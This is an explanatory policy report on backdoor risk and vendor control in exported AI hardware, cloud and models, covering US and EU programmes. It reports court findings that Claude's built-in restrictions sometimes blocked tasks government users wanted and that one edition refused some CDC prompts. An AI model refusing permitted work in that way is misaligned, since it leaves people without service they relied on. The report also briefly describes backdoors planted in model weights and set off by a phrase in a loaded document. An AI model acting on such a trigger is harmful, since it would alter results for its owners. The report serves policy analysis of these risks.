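# Trusted supply chains and backdoor risk in AI infrastructure exported to allied nations

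## What a backdoor is and who keeps control of AI equipment after a sale

In AI policy, a trusted supply chain is a chain of companies that a buyer can rely on not to spy through, tamper with or switch off the technology they sell. The idea matters most to countries that import their AI. Only a few companies design the leading AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models, and only a few train the leading models, so most governments buy both from abroad or rent them over a network. An importing country, the buyer state, depends on equipment it cannot fully inspect and on companies that must obey the laws of another country, the supplier state.

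In October 2025 the US Department of Commerce launched the American AI Exports Program, which promotes the sale of whole AI systems to other countries. The law firm Steptoe lists the layers of such a "full-stack" package: chips and servers, AI models and security software, data pipelines, and cloud and networking services. A buyer that takes every layer from one country gets parts that should work together, but may also make them all subject to that country's laws.

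### Backdoors, mistakes and open control

A backdoor is a deliberately hidden way to get into, alter or control a system without its owner's permission, whereas a vulnerability is an unintended flaw that an attacker can use. It is hard to tell from inspecting a machine whether a flaw was intended. Official definitions do not always distinguish backdoors from vulnerabilities. The *backdoor* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes one as "an undocumented way of gaining access", which would cover a test account that an engineer forgot to delete. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* reproduces a narrower definition from a US government commission, "an intentionally designed vulnerability".

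*Backdoors*, by the computer scientists Thomas and Francillon, breaks every backdoor into four parts. An input source carries a signal into the system, a trigger checks for the right signal, a payload runs once the trigger fires, and the system ends in a privileged state, where the intruder can do or see what only the owner should. One example is a D-Link router. Its settings page took requests over the network (the input source) and checked whether the visitor's browser identified itself with a fixed string, which contained the words "joel backdoor" when read backwards (the trigger). If it did, the router skipped the password check (the payload) and treated the visitor as a logged-in user (the privileged state).

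A backdoor can be disguised as an ordinary bug. Thomas and Francillon describe a login routine that copies a username and password into a space of 80 characters without checking their length. A longer entry overwrites neighbouring memory, and a skilled attacker can craft one that makes the program run instructions of the attacker's choosing. The routine contains a backdoor if the programmer left out the length check on purpose and a vulnerability if the programmer forgot it, but the code is identical either way. Thomas and Francillon call the disguised kind a deniable backdoor and conclude that no technical test can distinguish it from a mistake.

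Evidence from outside the code sometimes shows whether a flaw was deliberate. If a project records every edit, investigators can find out who inserted a flaw and when. Thomas and Francillon cite a failed attempt to plant a backdoor in the Linux operating system in 2003. With closed software, an analyst can compare successive versions and ask whether a change had any legitimate purpose. Both methods rely on human judgement about motive, and a foreign buyer seldom has the edit history. All eleven real backdoors in Thomas and Francillon's catalogue were blatant. Blatant backdoors may be the usual kind, or they may only be the kind investigators recognise, because investigators who found a deniable backdoor would probably record it as a bug.

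A kill switch lets someone other than the owner disable a system remotely. A hidden kill switch is a kind of backdoor, but a seller may also disclose one. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, denies that its products contain backdoors or kill switches. It was responding to calls for mandatory controls in chips. The same debate covers location verification, which checks that an exported chip is in the country it was approved for. Nvidia compares a hardwired kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It contrasts this with optional monitoring and patching software, which works with the customer's knowledge and consent. The denial is the company's own claim about its products, and it doesn't address how much power the company gets from writing the patches.

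Vendor control is the power a supplier openly keeps over equipment after a sale, through updates, licences, keys, support or hosting. To distinguish it from a backdoor, *Backdoor* (Zdziarski, 2016) proposes a test of intent, consent and access, and a mechanism must meet all three parts to count as a backdoor. An update channel that the buyer accepted in the contract is deliberate and gives the vendor access, but because the buyer consented to it, it is vendor control, even if the buyer later becomes uneasy about it.

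### Who can change each layer after delivery

Nobody can rewire a chip once it has left the factory, so power over the **chip design** lies with the people who could alter it beforehand. These are the designer's own staff and the outside firms that license ready-made circuit blocks and design software to the designer. A malicious change to the circuit, called a hardware trojan, can be very small. Cryptographers have described a processor that multiplies every pair of 64-bit numbers correctly except one. Ordinary testing would almost certainly miss that pair among the 2<sup>128</sup> possible ones, but an attacker who knew it and could get the two numbers to the chip could use the single wrong answer to expose an encryption key.

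During **manufacture**, the foundry, the plant that turns a finished design into silicon, can also make the same kind of change because it works from the full layout. After delivery, the designer and the foundry can reach the circuit only through something already in it.

The **server board** contains a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart, repair and reconfigure the machine remotely. CISA (2023), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, notes that these controllers operate apart from the operating system and work even when the server is shut down. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that attackers can use the controller's software to command a server while bypassing the usual security tools. They could disable the checks that protect a server's start-up or manipulate data on attached disks, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA,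 NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs*.

The company that sells a server may not have written its controller software. HPE, ASUS and ASRock all use controller software from AMI. Daily Security Review's *CISA Confirms Active Exploitation of Critical AMI MegaRAC BMC Vulnerability* describes a flaw in AMI's software that let attackers skip the login and take complete control of a server. Attackers were already exploiting it. CISA classed the flaw as a vulnerability, but it gave intruders the same access that a backdoor would have given them, across several brands of server.

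**Firmware and drivers** change often. Firmware is the low-level software stored in a device that starts and controls its hardware, and drivers connect the device to the operating system. Vendors commonly sign firmware with a secret key, and the device rejects any version without that signature. This prevents outsiders from installing their own firmware, but it also means that the vendor can change the firmware and the owner can't. An owner can decline an update, but the device then keeps every vulnerability the update would have fixed.

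**Cloud control software** assigns jobs to machines, manages user accounts and keeps customers' work separate. If the buyer rents the service, the provider's staff run this software and can change it at any time. If the buyer installs it in its own building, the vendor has access only through updates, licence renewals and support sessions. Remote attestation and confidential computing are designed to limit a cloud provider's access. In remote attestation, a chip signs a statement about what it is running. Confidential computing uses hardware protection meant to hide data from the machine's operator.

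**Model weights** are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run them on their own machines. The publisher then has no access to that copy, but a backdoor planted during training would still be in it.

Closed models can also run beyond their maker's reach. Much of what is public about this comes from litigation between the US Department of War (the Pentagon) and Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude. In March 2026 the Department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop contract terms against using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In a memorandum, the Department warned of "hidden biases or backdoors" and of a vendor that could disable the model mid-operation. Anthropic answered that it has no kill switch and cannot see its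 models once the Pentagon deploys them, as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported.

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that a deployed Claude model is static and that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it or see the Department's prompts. To change the model, Anthropic must train a new one to replace it, and the Department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. These facts rest on Anthropic's own declarations, but the government did not rebut them, though it had every reason to contest them.

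The vendor's influence comes earlier, in training. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that a second court, the federal appeals court in Washington, observed that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped tasks that government users wanted done. The absence of a kill switch did not persuade the judges. They reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The two courts' technical accounts are compatible. A buyer that freezes a model avoids the vendor's later decisions, but the model becomes outdated, much as an owner who declines firmware updates keeps the old flaws.

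A **hosted model** runs on machines that the vendor or its cloud partner operates, and the buyer only sends requests and receives answers. The vendor can replace the model, tighten its filters, keep logs or close the account without touching anything the buyer owns. Safeguards can also differ between editions of one product. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that commercial Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. The edition for national security users has only a monitor, which cannot intervene and whose scores Anthropic cannot see. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial edition it was using refused some prompts, so the agency lost part of a service it relied on even though no one had hidden anything. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to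 fix the problem.

### Three routes and four harms

A buyer can be harmed through hidden access, the vendor's control of the equipment, or a legal order to the vendor. If a cluster of servers stops working, a trojan may have been triggered, the vendor may have let a licence lapse, or the supplier state may have ordered the vendor to end support. A government that can give such an order doesn't need a backdoor, because it can use whatever control the vendor has. The US government came close to doing this domestically in its dispute with Anthropic. In February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth warned that he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to compel the company to supply Claude without its restrictions.

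The four kinds of harm are reading data, altering results, locating equipment and disabling it. An owner would notice a disabled cluster within minutes, but can mistake altered results for an AI model's ordinary errors. Copying a file or reporting the equipment's location may leave no sign.

American judges disagree about whether hidden access and open control are the same danger in law. In August 2026, the California court ruled that Anthropic was not covered by a statute on the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system. On 25 September, the appeals court applied a different statute with broader wording and held, 2–1, that a supplier can "manipulate" a product openly and with good motives and still be a supply chain risk. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at "intentionally subversive acts, carried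 out through deceptive means", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, shares her view. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

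Hidden access, vendor control and legal orders need different remedies, although the majority has a point that a ministry whose system rejects a command in a crisis gains little from knowing that the contract allowed it. Inspection and testing defend against hidden access, but not against a vendor lawfully revoking a licence. Better contract terms, spare parts and a second supplier help against vendor control. A government's legal order to the vendor can override the contract, so protection against it has to come from owning systems that the vendor cannot reach, or from choosing a vendor that the government cannot command.

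### An invented example: a ministry's AI cluster

Suppose an allied country's defence ministry buys a cluster of 10,000 AI servers and installs it in its own data centre. The ministry runs an open-weight model on the cluster to sort intelligence reports. It also connects the cluster to a second model, hosted by a foreign company, for planning and drafting. The ministry owns the building, the machines and a copy of one model. The table lists the outsiders who could still affect the system.

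| Outside party | What it could still do | Route | Possible harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer, its licensors and the foundry | Set off a trojan in the circuit | Hidden access | Any of the four |
| Chip vendor's software teams | Issue or withhold firmware and drivers; end a software licence | Vendor control, or hidden access inside an update | Any of the four |
| Server maker and the author of the management controller's software | Enter through a secret account; issue or withhold updates | Hidden access or vendor control | Any of the four |
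| Makers of switches, network cards and storage | The same, within their own devices | Hidden access or vendor control | Any of the four |
| Vendor of the cluster's control software | Change it through updates; refuse a licence renewal; look around during a support session | Vendor control | Any of the four |
| Shippers and repair contractors | Swap or add a part | Hidden access | Any of the four |
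| Publisher of the open-weight model, and anyone who modified or passed on the copy | Set off a trigger planted in the weights | Hidden access | Mainly altered results |
| Company that hosts the second model | Read requests, change or filter answers, close the account | Vendor control | Reading, altering, disabling |
| Cloud and network companies that carry the hosted service | Interrupt it; in some arrangements, read the traffic | Vendor control | Reading, disabling |
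| Governments with authority over any of these companies | Order the company to act or to stop serving the ministry | Legal order | Whatever the company itself could do |
| Criminals and hostile states | Exploit a flaw that nobody planted | A vulnerability | Any of the four |

The ministry can weaken many of these parties' control over the cluster by disconnecting it from outside networks. It would then lose the hosted model and have to carry updates in by hand, and a supplier state could still cut off updates and spare parts. A backdoor already inside the cluster could also still activate. Thomas and Francillon point out that a trigger can take its signal from the system clock. For the open-weight model, the signal could be a phrase in a document that the ministry's own analysts load. Scale increases the risk because 10,000 identical servers share the same firmware, and one bad update could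 reach them all.

Buyers and their advisers disagree about whom to trust. Some would rely on suppliers from allied countries, whose governments share the buyer's interests and would lose a great deal by betraying it. Others would not let any foreign supplier, even an allied one, keep control over a system the state cannot do without. A third group would trust only what the buyer can check for itself, wherever the equipment comes from.

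## The case for relying on suppliers from allied countries

The argument for allied suppliers starts with the fact that inspection cannot reliably rule out a backdoor. A leading AI chip has more than a hundred billion transistors, and a backdoor can be made to look like a mistake. Even if an inspection finds nothing, the next firmware update could introduce one. The US government and its partners therefore advise buyers to judge the supplier, and above all the government it has to obey. The relevant questions are whether that government could order the company to spy on a customer, whether the company could refuse or challenge the order in court, and whether the customer would ever hear about it.

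The argument for allied suppliers is that they are safer even if their managers are no more honest than anyone else's. An allied government has the same main adversaries as the buyer and needs the buyer's cooperation in other matters. Judges, journalists and opposition politicians can expose a secret order, and a chip maker caught helping its government spy on allies could lose much of its foreign business. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon partly supports this view, because the company could fight its own government in open court. But the Pentagon also threatened to compel the company, which is evidence against that view.

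### What China's intelligence law requires

The usual evidence against Chinese suppliers is Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work and to keep its secrets. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies request that help. On a plain reading, a Chinese company asked to help spy on a foreign customer must agree and must not tell the customer.

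Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, disputed this reading. In 2018 it gave the US telecoms regulator a declaration by lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun, who argued that no Chinese law lets the state order a manufacturer to plant a backdoor. The 2017 law does contain qualifications. Article 7 requires cooperation "in accordance with law", and Article 8 requires the agencies to respect the rights of individuals and organisations.

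Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied to the lawyers in 2019 that the wording of a statute matters little if no court will stop the state from going beyond it. If Clarke is right, the 2017 law adds little to the case against Huawei, because Beijing could put pressure on the company before the law existed and could still do so if it were repealed. The case then rests on China's political system, in which no independent court can protect a company from the ruling party. This is a stronger argument than one based on a disputed statute, but it implies a standard of judicial independence that some of America's own partners would struggle to meet. It also shows only what Beijing could demand of a supplier, not that it has made such demands.

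### How 5G turned the argument into policy

Governments first applied this reasoning to 5G mobile networks. In August 2018 Australia warned its operators about vendors likely to receive orders from a foreign government that conflict with Australian law. The guidance named no company, but it shut out the Chinese vendors Huawei and ZTE.

In May 2019 officials from 32 countries met in Prague, and the chair published the Prague Proposals, a non-binding list of principles. They advised buyers to weigh the risk that a foreign state would influence a supplier, considering that state's model of governance and whether it had agreements on security or data protection. The EU's 5G toolbox of January 2020 turned the same idea into a procedure. It asked each member state to rate its suppliers and to limit the use of high-risk ones in sensitive parts of the network, or exclude them where necessary. Those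 parts include the core, which routes traffic and manages subscribers. The criteria came from an EU risk assessment of October 2019 and included a supplier's links to a foreign government, that country's laws and democratic checks, and its power to apply pressure through the place of manufacture. They also covered the quality of the supplier's products and security practices.

The US Clean Network of 2020 relied much more on vendors' country of origin. The State Department asked other countries to keep "untrusted" vendors, mainly Chinese ones, out of their mobile networks, app stores, cloud services and undersea cables. By the end of that year, the department counted more than 50 countries as members.

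Britain restricted Huawei's role in its 5G networks before it decided to exclude the company. In January 2020 the government barred Huawei from the core of the networks and capped its share of the rest at 35%. It allowed Huawei that share partly because British engineers had been inspecting the company's equipment for years. In May the United States cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that it could no longer vouch for future products built around substitute chips. That conclusion, rather than any newly found backdoor, led the government in July to ban purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and to tell operators to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The government expected its decisions on Huawei that year to delay the 5G rollout by two to three years and to cost up to £2 billion.

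The EU toolbox is not binding, so each government decides for itself whether to restrict suppliers. By June 2023 only ten of the 27 member states had used it to restrict or exclude suppliers, although the European Commission, the EU's executive, judged Huawei and ZTE materially riskier than their competitors. Germany did not agree a timetable with its operators until 2024, and it gave them until the end of 2026 to remove Chinese components from the network core. In January 2026 the Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would make restrictions compulsory. It would allow the EU to identify countries that pose a cybersecurity concern and restrict their suppliers in critical sectors. Mobile operators would have 36 months from the publication of a list of high-risk suppliers to remove key components. Huawei objected that the proposal judged companies by country of origin instead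 of by evidence and technical standards. The European Parliament and the member states have not yet adopted the proposal.

### The American AI Exports Program

The United States has extended the idea to AI. In Executive Order 14320, signed in July 2025, President Trump told the Department of Commerce to promote complete American AI packages abroad and to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. The programme was slow to start, and Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* described its rollout as "sometimes marred by confusion". Companies could apply from 1 April 2026.

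The International Trade Administration, the Commerce agency that runs the programme, sets out the rules in *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). A consortium of companies must offer all five layers of an AI system, and the origin rules differ by layer. The lead company must be American, and even the US subsidiary of a foreign group cannot lead. The notice also uses the category "country of concern", taken from a defence law. CyberScoop's *Commerce setting up new AI export regime* gives China and Russia as examples and explains the worry that their security laws may force companies to work with the government or hand over data, which is the same argument made about Article 7.

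| Layer | Main rule on origin |
|---|---|
| Chips, servers, storage, cloud and networking | At least 51% US content by value normally satisfies the content test; applicants must disclose products from companies based in or controlled from a country of concern |
| Data pipelines and labelling | No member based in, or majority-owned from, a country of concern |
| AI models | Owner at least 51% American, with no control from a country of concern; an American company may instead deploy and support another country's open-weight model, unless a developer from a country of concern made it |
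| Security for models and systems | Same as for data |
| Applications | Same as for data |

The programme favours American suppliers rather than allied suppliers in general. Companies from allied countries can join a consortium, but normally not as the largest hardware supplier or as the owner of a closed model. In exceptional cases Commerce may accept one in either role as a "National Champion Enterprise", but only in packages for its own country. A South Korean chip maker could therefore be the largest hardware supplier in a package for South Korea but not in one for Japan.

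The notice requires the lead company to describe how the package will protect privacy and secure its software and AI systems, and which American or comparable cybersecurity standards it will meet. Officials then weigh the security design alongside export-control risks, the aims of the executive order and compliance with the programme's rules. They base their decision on whether the package serves the US national interest, and use no scoring formula.

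Consortia submitted 78 applications by the deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November 2026, Commerce approved the first 33 packages. Nineteen companies lead them, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026). The programme is now called the American SI Exports Program, after "Super Intelligence". In *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, Stan (2026) describes the business software company's package as AI agents that run on its own and other companies' models, through its cloud system on US infrastructure. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for single deals that leave out some layers.

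US diplomats will now offer foreign governments and companies a "menu" of the approved packages. Approval also brings faster review of export licences and help in finding federal finance. It does not guarantee a licence or a loan, so a buyer that picks a package may still have to wait for US government permission to receive the chips.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is the diplomatic side of the same policy. The State Department launched this group of governments in December 2025 to secure the supply of what AI needs, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) sees it as the "front-end" of the effort to promote American technology.

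The founding declaration, reprinted in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, repeatedly uses "trusted" without defining it. Members support a "trusted ecosystem of AI developers and vendors" and promise partners access to the full range of AI technology. They seek to build "only trusted information networks", including data centres, free from the control of countries or entities of concern. This condition on who controls a network is the closest the text comes to a criterion. The declaration doesn't name the countries of concern, set a technical standard or create a body to carry out checks. Ng (2025) noted in *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain* that the declaration is also non-binding.

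Pax Silica's loose terms made it easy to join. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, a timeline from a Washington technology think tank, lists seven signatories at the launch: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 there were 25. Thirty-five countries backed a separate 2026 statement on widening access to AI.

The EU took longer to join Pax Silica. In March 2026 its member states failed to give the Commission a mandate to negotiate, and Agence Europe's *Semiconductors* reported that France would have voted against it. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* reported that France saw the initiative as an attempt to colonise Europe and as contradicting the EU's plans for technological sovereignty, though France disputed that it alone had held up the mandate. Member states' representatives approved participation without discussion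 on 3 June, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US ‘Pax silica’ initiative* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the signature on 25 June and presented it as a contribution to sovereignty. The EU can take part and still pursue technological sovereignty because signing does not commit it to any purchase or supplier.

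Pax Silica has since added plans, but few have reached the spending stage. On 15 November 2026, ten members, including Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, signed the San Francisco Declaration, which proposes five working groups, one of them on technology security. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found that the declaration leaves open how it will be implemented. The State Department has announced a plan to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not determine how much Congress had approved or the department had spent.

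One project that does involve technical checking is a cargo system, starting in Panama, for which the State Department offered up to $50 million. The system would use cryptography to verify shipments and AI to pick out risky ones. It could help show that a crate of servers took the declared route, but it would not show whether someone had altered the servers before they were packed.

### Does "trusted" rest on a test?

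In both American initiatives, eligibility depends on origin, while technical security is left to description and judgement. The April notice excludes any data or software company that a country of concern controls, however good its engineering, and sets no comparable hurdle for American companies. It doesn't require an independent laboratory to examine the chips, firmware or models, and the standards it names would not fill that gap. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, for example, helps organisations manage their security risks but is not a method for finding hardware trojans.

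Officials nevertheless describe the packages in general terms as trustworthy. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that American systems are "built on trusted hardware", and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios spoke of a "trusted, sovereign AI stack". The government making this judgement also wants the sales. According to the April notice, a proposal will generally have a stronger case if US help could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and a rival's from a country of concern. China's official press emphasises this commercial interest. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) calls the San Francisco group "an exclusive small circle" that politicises the AI supply chain. Beijing has its own sales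 to protect, and neither government offers buyers a way to test whether the systems are trustworthy.

The best reply to critics is that the test they want doesn't exist. If no laboratory can certify that a chip is free of backdoors, a certificate would give false comfort, and the supplier's legal and political position is the most useful information left. This argument is persuasive for hidden access, where inspection is weakest, but less so for ordinary security, where laboratories can check whether a device accepts unsigned firmware or ships with a known flaw. A rule based on origin would have allowed AMI's server controller software despite its flaw, because AMI is an American company. An allied buyer could reasonably use origin to draw up a shortlist and then test the equipment on it.

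Supporters also deny that the aim is to exclude others. The Tribune's *US forms Pax Silica with allies* quotes the State Department as saying the initiative "is not about isolating others". Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* reports that when India signed in February 2026, Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who leads Pax Silica, presented it as a refusal of "weaponised dependency". He was referring to China's hold on minerals and manufacturing. On this argument, buying from partners spreads the risk, though it does so less for a country that replaces several Chinese suppliers with one American package.

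### Allied products with foreign parts

A product's brand is a poor guide to where its parts come from. Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland, the main Western alternatives to Huawei in 5G, have both manufactured in China. Article 7 applies to all organisations, so on the strict reading it also covers the Chinese subsidiary of a European company. AI hardware also comes from several countries. American companies design most of the leading chips, but TSMC of Taiwan makes most of them, and they often use South Korean memory.

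The exports programme handles this mainly through its 51% rule, which is a poor measure of security. The percentage counts value added by manufacturing in the United States, so a Taiwanese or Korean part lowers it as much as a Chinese part of the same price. It also gives the most weight to the most expensive parts. A $30 management controller would make up only 0.01% of the value of a $300,000 AI server, yet whoever controls it may be able to control the whole machine. Applicants must name only the two largest additional hardware providers by value, so a small firm that writes controller firmware would probably never be listed.

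The rules on countries of concern address the security problem more directly. Under the notice, companies from those countries cannot be consortium members, subcontractors or local partners. The notice also requires applicants to disclose hardware that such companies provide, which would be unnecessary if the ban covered every maker of parts. An approved package can therefore apparently still contain some Chinese components. The disclosure goes to the Commerce Department, which intends to protect confidential business information, so a buyer may have to ask the consortium for the parts list.

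The programme's defenders can answer that nobody could build an AI server today from one country's parts, or perhaps even from allied parts alone. Disclosure at least lets officials question a risky component without rejecting the whole package. The 51% threshold in the notice is also a presumption, so officials can reject a package that meets it or approve one that doesn't. These answers explain the rule as industrial policy, but an approved package still comes with no public guarantee about the origin of its most sensitive parts.

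### Who counts as an ally

The 5G criteria covered a supplier state's governance, laws and democratic checks, but Pax Silica seems to select its members differently. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* finds that membership reflects what each country can contribute: chip-making from Japan and South Korea, minerals from Australia, and energy and state capital from Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The two Gulf monarchies, which have separate AI agreements with Washington, would be difficult cases under the Prague Proposals. Membership of Pax Silica is therefore not evidence that a country has independent courts, which matters if such courts are the reason to trust American suppliers and distrust Chinese ones.

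Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, concedes that critics call the group non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, but he defends its breadth. He argues that no country can supply the chips, minerals, energy and networks alone, and that countries left outside may choose less secure AI. He also warns that the effort will weaken if partners see no clear benefits. This is a good argument for a broad trading coalition, but it does not explain why a buyer should trust equipment because it came from a member.

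American officials apply the word "trusted" to customers as well. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) offers the technology to "trusted foreign buyers", but a country that is a partner in one US programme can be treated as a diversion risk under another. Singapore was a founding signatory of Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. Four days later a US rule took effect that requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore and four other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which sets out the rule, says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the United States can avoid the requirement by meeting reporting conditions, but a Singaporean company buying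 for its own data centre cannot.

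## The case for freedom from any foreign supplier's control

Critics of the allied-supplier approach worry about orders that are lawful in the United States, a risk that remains even if American companies are honest and American courts are strong. An independent court can protect a company from an illegal demand, but it will also enforce a legal one, and the foreign customer has no vote on the law. A ministry that moves its records and AI tools to a foreign cloud may also need years to move them out, and in that time the supplier state may elect leaders with different aims.

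The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June 2026, puts this argument into a draft law. Three weeks later, the Commission announced that it had signed the Pax Silica declaration. The risks listed in the draft law include sabotage, espionage and coercion through embargoes, sanctions or lock-in. Coercion can work without anyone giving an order. If one government could cut off another country's access to its hospital records, that country's ministers would have to consider this during a trade dispute, even if nobody mentioned it.

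Two US legal powers cause most of the concern. The CLOUD Act can require US companies to hand over data they store abroad, and sanctions law can require them to stop serving particular people. *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (Propp, 2026) describes how US sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, who lost access to payment cards and online marketplaces, came to symbolize the risk of being cut off. A US order on Anthropic's models in June 2026 raised a similar worry about AI.

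France took up the cause first, pressing more than five years ago for an industrial policy to build European cloud companies. Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark and other free-market governments in northern Europe resisted. Propp finds that most of these northern sceptics had come to support the idea by 2026. He links the change to the sanctions, President Trump's ambition to acquire Greenland and Mario Draghi's 2024 report on Europe's weak technology sector. The Dutch government recently stopped an American company from buying the operator of the national ID system, citing the CLOUD Act as a reason. The northern states may still disagree with France about the remedy, because a government can want a stronger European industry without wanting to ban foreign owners from public contracts.

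Europe would find it hard to leave its American suppliers quickly. According to the European Commission, EU companies' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. Three non-EU companies, which Propp identifies as Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Google, hold more than 70% of the market.

Like the legal case against Huawei, the argument shows what a government could demand of a supplier but not how likely it is to make the demand. The court sanctions are evidence that Washington will use its powers against individuals in allied countries, but cutting off a ministry would be a larger step. European governments have similar powers. According to Propp, Belgium, Denmark, France, Ireland and Spain can compel companies to produce evidence stored abroad, and EU sanctions have led an American cloud provider to suspend a customer outside the EU.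 This does not weaken a European public body's reasons for choosing a European supplier, since the body is subject to European law anyway. For a buyer in Asia or Africa, however, a European supplier is as foreign as an American one.

### What the Cloud and AI Development Act would require

The draft law sorts cloud services into four "Union assurance levels". The table summarises the main criteria in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). It also gives the Commission's estimates, as Propp reports them, of how many public contracts would fall under each level.

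| Level | Data, staff and support | Ownership and foreign interference | Software | Share of contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data and equipment in the EU; support may come from outside under controls | Foreign owner allowed, unless its home country requires early reports of software flaws | Must meet current cybersecurity standards | About 70% |
| 2 | Data, equipment, staff and support in the EU | Foreign owner allowed, if the provider shows that neither the owner nor its government can read data, disrupt the service or impose sanctions through it | Full list of components; source-code audits of foreign security components; a block on remote features that could disrupt the service | About 20% |
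| 3 | As level 2, with staff who are EU citizens | No foreign control, unless the Commission has approved the country concerned | As level 2 | Under 10% |
| 4 | As level 3; sensitive data can never leave the EU | No foreign control, without exception | No foreign control over how the software develops | About 1% |

At the first three levels, the customer can waive the rule on where its data stays. Providers assess themselves for level 1, but for the higher levels they must pay an independent auditor and submit to a review every year.

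Public bodies and EU institutions would normally have to use at least level 1. Within a year of the law's entry into force, and every two years after that, each member state would identify the public activities that help preserve public order and decide which need level 2, 3 or 4. It would look at defence, national security, borders, policing and justice, and at public activities in sectors such as energy, health, transport and water. A body whose current service doesn't meet the required level would have at most 12 months to switch to one that does.

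Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* reported that these assessments would remain within the member states' competence. However, the draft lets the Commission set the level itself if it finds a government's choice inadequate. A public body may also depart from the rules in exceptional cases if no adequate alternative exists, if a similar tender in the past year attracted no suitable bidder, or if compliance would cost disproportionately more.

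The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must both agree before the proposal becomes law. The European Parliamentary Research Service's briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), updated on 18 November, still classed it as legislation in progress. Parliament had a draft report by then, and Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026) described members who wanted the law both to give Europe more control over essential technology and to help its companies grow. Whether the rules should bind private companies that run critical services remains undecided. The Commission's draft lets such companies assess their own risks and allows the Commission to make these assessments compulsory later. Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements* reported that Connect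 Europe, the telecoms operators' association, welcomed the general direction of Parliament's draft but urged caution on this point.

### Why American companies would struggle to reach the top levels

Level 3 bars any provider under the control of a foreign country or company. Microsoft's European subsidiaries would fail because their parent is American, regardless of where they kept their servers or whom they employed. Providers from countries that the Commission has approved are exempt, and the draft sets six conditions for approval. The United States meets part of the first, because the EU has accepted its data protection as adequate for companies that join a transatlantic privacy scheme.

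The other conditions are harder to meet. An approved country must have no power to make a provider disrupt its service or enforce foreign sanctions that European law does not recognise. American sanctions law appears to fail that test. The country must also have no measures that impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology, and US restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips could breach that condition. *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*, an analysis by the Irish law firm William Fry, concludes that the CLOUD Act in practice closes level 3 to a US company acting alone. American cloud companies cannot fix these problems by redesigning their services, because only Congress or the president can change the powers involved. Level 4 has no exception for approved countries, and it adds the test on control of software.

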